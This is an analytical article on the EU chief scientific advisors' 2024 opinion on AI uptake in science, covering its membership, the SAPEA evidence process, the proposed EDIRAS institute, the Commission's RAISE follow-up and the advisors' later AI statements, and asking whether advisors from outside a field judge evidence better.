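The seven members who adopted the 2024 AI opinion included a historian, a plant biologist and a social psychologist, but no computer scientist. The Group's *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) lists the members and their posts, and shows who prepared the text.

| Member | Field | Part in the opinion |
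|---|---|---|
| Nicole Grobert (chair) | Nanomaterials | Co-lead |
| Alberto Melloni | History of Christianity | Co-lead |
| Maarja Kruusmaa | Biorobotics | Prepared it with the co-leads |
| Nebojša Nakićenović (deputy chair) | Energy economics and systems analysis | Endorsed it |
| Naomi Ellemers | Social and behavioural sciences | Endorsed it |
| Eric Lambin | Geography and sustainability | Endorsed it |
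| Eva Zažímalová | Plant biology | Endorsed it |

The three who prepared the opinion endorsed it too. It is unclear when Nakićenović became deputy chair.

### From the request to the opinion

Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president who was also acting research commissioner, asked for the advice in July 2023, according to SAPEA. The opinion also lists Iliana Ivanova, who became research commissioner later that year, as a requester. They wanted to know how the Commission could speed up the responsible adoption of AI in science. The question was therefore much more about how researchers use AI than about how to build it.

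SAPEA's evidence review, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), has the same title as the opinion but different authors. Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli of the Dalle Molle institute for AI research in Switzerland chaired a working group of six that included Karen Yeung of Birmingham Law School. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University was originally co-chair and helped select the experts, but she left on 7 September 2023, before the evidence review began. Rizzoli replaced her twelve days later, and SAPEA gave no reason for the change.

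The working group had from October 2023 to January 2024 to do its work. SAPEA held four workshops, on foresight, people, policy and the scientific process. Specialists at Cardiff University prepared a rapid literature review for each. Members of the Group other than the three in charge also attended the workshops. Independent scientists then peer-reviewed the evidence report.

The Group also consulted people outside SAPEA. Four experts gave further evidence, and the Group described their fields as technology governance, the digital economy, innovation policy and open innovation. In February 2024, five people acted as a sounding board for the draft recommendations. Two of them, Stefan Leijnen and Cecilia Rikap, had already given evidence that helped inform the draft.

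Seventeen stakeholders heard the preliminary results in March. Most came from research organisations, university networks and library associations, and one came from Google. The opinion is dated 27 March, leaving little time to act on their comments. The opinion and the evidence review came out on 15 April (ERA Portal Austria, *Scientific Advice Mechanism releases policy recommendations on AI uptake in R&I*, 2024).

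### What the Group recommended

The members' main recommendation was a publicly funded European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), spread over many sites. It would give researchers at public universities and non-profit institutes computing power, cloud services, carefully prepared data, training and access to specialists from other disciplines. A new European AI in Science Council would provide funding, including for researchers less familiar with AI. The members also wanted the EU to monitor how AI affects research, raise the quality of scientific data, give all researchers fair access to it and pay for AI tools designed for scientific work. They asked for strict guidelines limiting the use of AI in peer review and judging grant applications, and for tools to monitor and report misuse, such as fraud or the development of biological weapons.

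The case for the institute was based on a shift of power from universities to companies. SAPEA had found that academic institutions led in releasing important machine-learning systems until 2014, when industry overtook them. One reason for the institute was to counter the dominance of a few corporations over AI infrastructure, according to *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), the Scientific Advice Mechanism's one-page summary of the opinion.

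The idea for the institute came from others, who had already proposed a "CERN for AI", a large publicly owned AI facility modelled on the physics laboratory. SAPEA's foresight workshop had also discussed it. The Group backed a version with many sites and no single flagship goal, which would concentrate on helping researchers in any field to use AI.

### What the Commission has done since

The advice was not binding, but the Commission adopted something close to its central proposal eighteen months later. The Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) announced RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a "virtual institute" to pool researchers, computing power, data and funding. According to a footnote, SAM's recommendations informed the strategy. Commission officials also cited two well-known reports on the European economy as reasons for using AI to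 raise productivity, so the Group was one of several influences.

The Commission set aside 108 million euros for a pilot that began at a Copenhagen summit in November 2025, according to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Science*. This is a small sum for an institute meant to serve a continent's scientists. The EU's Horizon Europe programme had already put more than 8 billion euros into AI since 2021.

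In its proposal, the Group was especially concerned with disciplines that seldom use AI, whereas RAISE centres on networks for leading researchers and a network of laboratories working on advanced AI. The Commission does plan training and fellowships to spread the benefits more widely. It wants RAISE to improve AI as well as help scientists use it.

Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* reported that the Commission has invited researchers to apply for a RAISE advisory board. The board will give scientific guidance, whereas the council the Group proposed would have had money to distribute.

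At a summit in October 2026, the Commission began collecting pledges of computing power, software, data and other help for RAISE. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the publisher Elsevier among the first to commit. Relying on such companies is in tension with the aim of reducing their control over public research. But the members had also recommended partnerships with the private sector, and the companies must show support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. At the same summit, the Commission presented its most extensive revision yet of its guidelines on generative AI in research, which the Group had said needed regular updating.

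### Whether it helps to be an outsider

The Scientific Advice Mechanism says the members' lack of subject expertise is "actually an advantage" because they can assess the evidence objectively, "without being distracted by their own opinions and priorities". It gives no data to support this. The 2024 AI opinion is a good test of the argument because AI was outside most of the members' fields.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. An AI researcher who advises on a new AI institute might hope to work there, or might fear losing funding to it. Specialists also take sides in disputes within their field, and a historian or a plant biologist has less reason to favour one school of AI research over another.

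Even members from outside AI had something to gain from the 2024 opinion. All seven were scientists or scholars, and they recommended more money, data and computing power for researchers in every discipline. The three members in charge were Grobert, who works on materials, Kruusmaa, who works on robotics, and Melloni, who works on history. Some of the details match their fields. The opinion includes advanced materials among the priorities for AI research, and it recommends investment in laboratory robotics and support for the historical and cultural sciences.

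This doesn't prove that they favoured their own subjects. There are good independent reasons to use AI in materials science, and the Commission had asked about science as a whole. The priorities also include personalised health, although no member in 2024 came from medicine. Still, it is hard to believe that members set aside their own opinions and priorities whenever they advise on someone else's field.

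Outsiders also depend heavily on the people who brief them. If the specialists in a SAPEA working group share a blind spot, members with no knowledge of the subject are unlikely to notice. The European Commission's *On the setting up of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors* (2015) requires the Group to assess the "robustness and limitations" of the evidence, which is difficult without some technical knowledge.

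In the opinion, the members quote SAPEA's description of "hallucination" in language models as the production of "seemingly random and irrelevant responses". The word usually refers to plausible, fluent statements that are false. These are more dangerous in science because a researcher will discard a random answer at once but may well cite an invented paper with a convincing title. A member who worked on language models would probably have corrected the description. However, it came from SAPEA's specialists and had passed peer review, so expertise did not guarantee accuracy.

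The recommendations on watermarks, hidden marks that identify material made with AI, raise a similar doubt. The members ask the EU to consider enforcing watermarks in one place and want them to be mandatory in another. They don't give evidence in either place that the marks would survive editing, or say how researchers would apply them to different kinds of data. Someone with a background in machine learning might have pressed for answers before the group recommended making watermarks compulsory.

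Half of the question concerned science, though, and the members knew a great deal about how researchers work. Zažímalová was running a national academy and Kruusmaa was a vice-rector for research. Their experience was relevant to training, shared facilities and the assessment of researchers, which take up much of the opinion.

The Group seems willing to assign members to opinions close to their own fields. It put Kruusmaa, the member closest to AI, on the team for this opinion, and had earlier put Cédric Villani and Janusz Bujnicki on the cybersecurity team. Grobert, a materials scientist, led the work on biodegradable plastics. There are exceptions. For example, a political scientist and two materials scientists were responsible for the 2020 opinion on climate and health.

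SAM's claim is therefore too strong. Members who work outside a subject can avoid some conflicts of interest, but they are also worse at checking what specialists tell them. A panel of seven can safely include one or two people who know the technology, since the other five or six are there to question them. The Commission may also invite specialists to take part in the Group's work, but they do not author the advice.

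The names on the opinion are not enough to establish whether the lack of an AI researcher in the Group affected its technical quality. They show who took responsibility for the text and that no member refused to endorse it, but not who wrote which recommendation, how much the secretariat contributed or whether anyone had doubts. Under its rules, the Group is supposed to seek consensus and involve all its members in everything it does, so a unanimous endorsement would be expected even after some disagreement. There is also no version by a panel with an AI researcher to compare with this one. A better test would be to ask specialists to judge the technical quality of many of the Group's opinions without knowing which members had been in charge.

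### The spread of fields in 2015, 2024 and 2025

This table sorts the members by the six broad fields in the Commission's criteria, with economists counted as social scientists.

| Field | November 2015 | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Bujnicki, Heuer, Slingo, Villani | Lambin, Zažímalová | None clearly |
| Medicine and health | Wegener | None | Slama, Srinivas |
| Engineering and materials | Fortunato | Grobert, Kruusmaa | Simeonidou |
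| Social sciences | Dykstra | Ellemers, Nakićenović | Ellemers, Kahanec |
| Humanities | None | Melloni | Izdebski |
| Discipline unclear from post | None | None | Łukasik |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Lambin's work on sustainability could count as social science, Henrik Wegener specialised in food safety rather than being a doctor, and Mangala Srinivas, an immunologist and cell biologist, could go under the natural sciences. Rafał Łukasik has a separate row because the list in EU Reporter gives his post but not his discipline.

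The founding members were the furthest from the balance that the criteria describe. Four of the seven were natural scientists, and none came from economics or the humanities. By March 2024 the fields were much more evenly represented, and only medicine was missing. Its absence mattered because the opinion made health one of its priorities, although the Group could draw on SAPEA and outside experts for medical expertise.

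The 2025 members come closest to meeting the criteria, if Srinivas's cell biology counts as natural science. But they include no physicist, mathematician or climate scientist, whereas the founding members included all three. With seven seats and six broad fields, the Commission can hardly avoid covering some areas thinly.

Computer science is not one of the six fields in the criteria, and none of the three line-ups had a member whose main field was AI. Each had somebody fairly close to computing. The 2015 line-up had Villani, whose mathematics AI researchers had begun to cite, and Bujnicki, who used computers to study biological molecules. The 2024 line-up had Kruusmaa, who works on robots, which need software to sense their surroundings and control their movements. The 2025 line-up had Dimitra Simeonidou, the networks specialist, who directs Bristol's Smart Internet Lab. Networks connect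 the machines that run AI, but knowing about them is different from knowing how an AI model learns or fails.

### AI advice from the Group appointed in 2025

The new members have advised on AI at least twice. In December 2025 they published a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre requested it, according to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*. SAPEA again reviewed the evidence, through a working group led by Tina Comes. In ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, Comes said that AI cannot easily overcome the fragmentation of crisis data, and that organisations need to prepare and connect their data first.

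The members asked for a technical assessment of the risks of AI tools, including cybersecurity and Europe's dependence on others. According to Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management*, they wanted it to compare the tools with other ways of doing the same job. They also wanted an inventory of the tools that national agencies already use. They recommended that humans remain at the centre of decisions and that staff train with other tools as well as AI.

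It is unclear who led this work. The statement lists its seven authors alphabetically, so Ellemers's name coming first does not mean that she led it. Simeonidou's background makes her a plausible lead, but there is no evidence that she was.

The second piece of advice is much broader. On 16 November 2026 the Group and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission on ethics, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The two groups argue that traditional safeguards are no longer enough for AI systems that act with growing independence. They want the EU to enforce its AI Act and other laws without weakening them. They would let low-risk uses spread quickly but require stronger testing and human oversight for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to withdraw. They also want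 continuous monitoring, independent evaluations and the reporting of incidents and near misses.

This is a marked change of emphasis from 2024, when the Group mainly discussed how to speed up the use of AI, partly because Vestager had asked specifically about uptake in science, while the joint statement covers AI throughout society. The membership had also changed almost completely, and Ellemers, the only member who stayed, was not among the three in charge of the 2024 AI opinion. As with the crisis statement, it is unclear which member led the Group's work on the joint statement.

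In their joint statement, the two groups say they want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and that this will take more scientific and technical expertise. They were writing about Europe's institutions in general, but the same reasoning applies to the Group. Members who advise on the safety of highly autonomous systems need to judge whether a test result is convincing, which depends more on technical knowledge than most of the advice on AI in science did.
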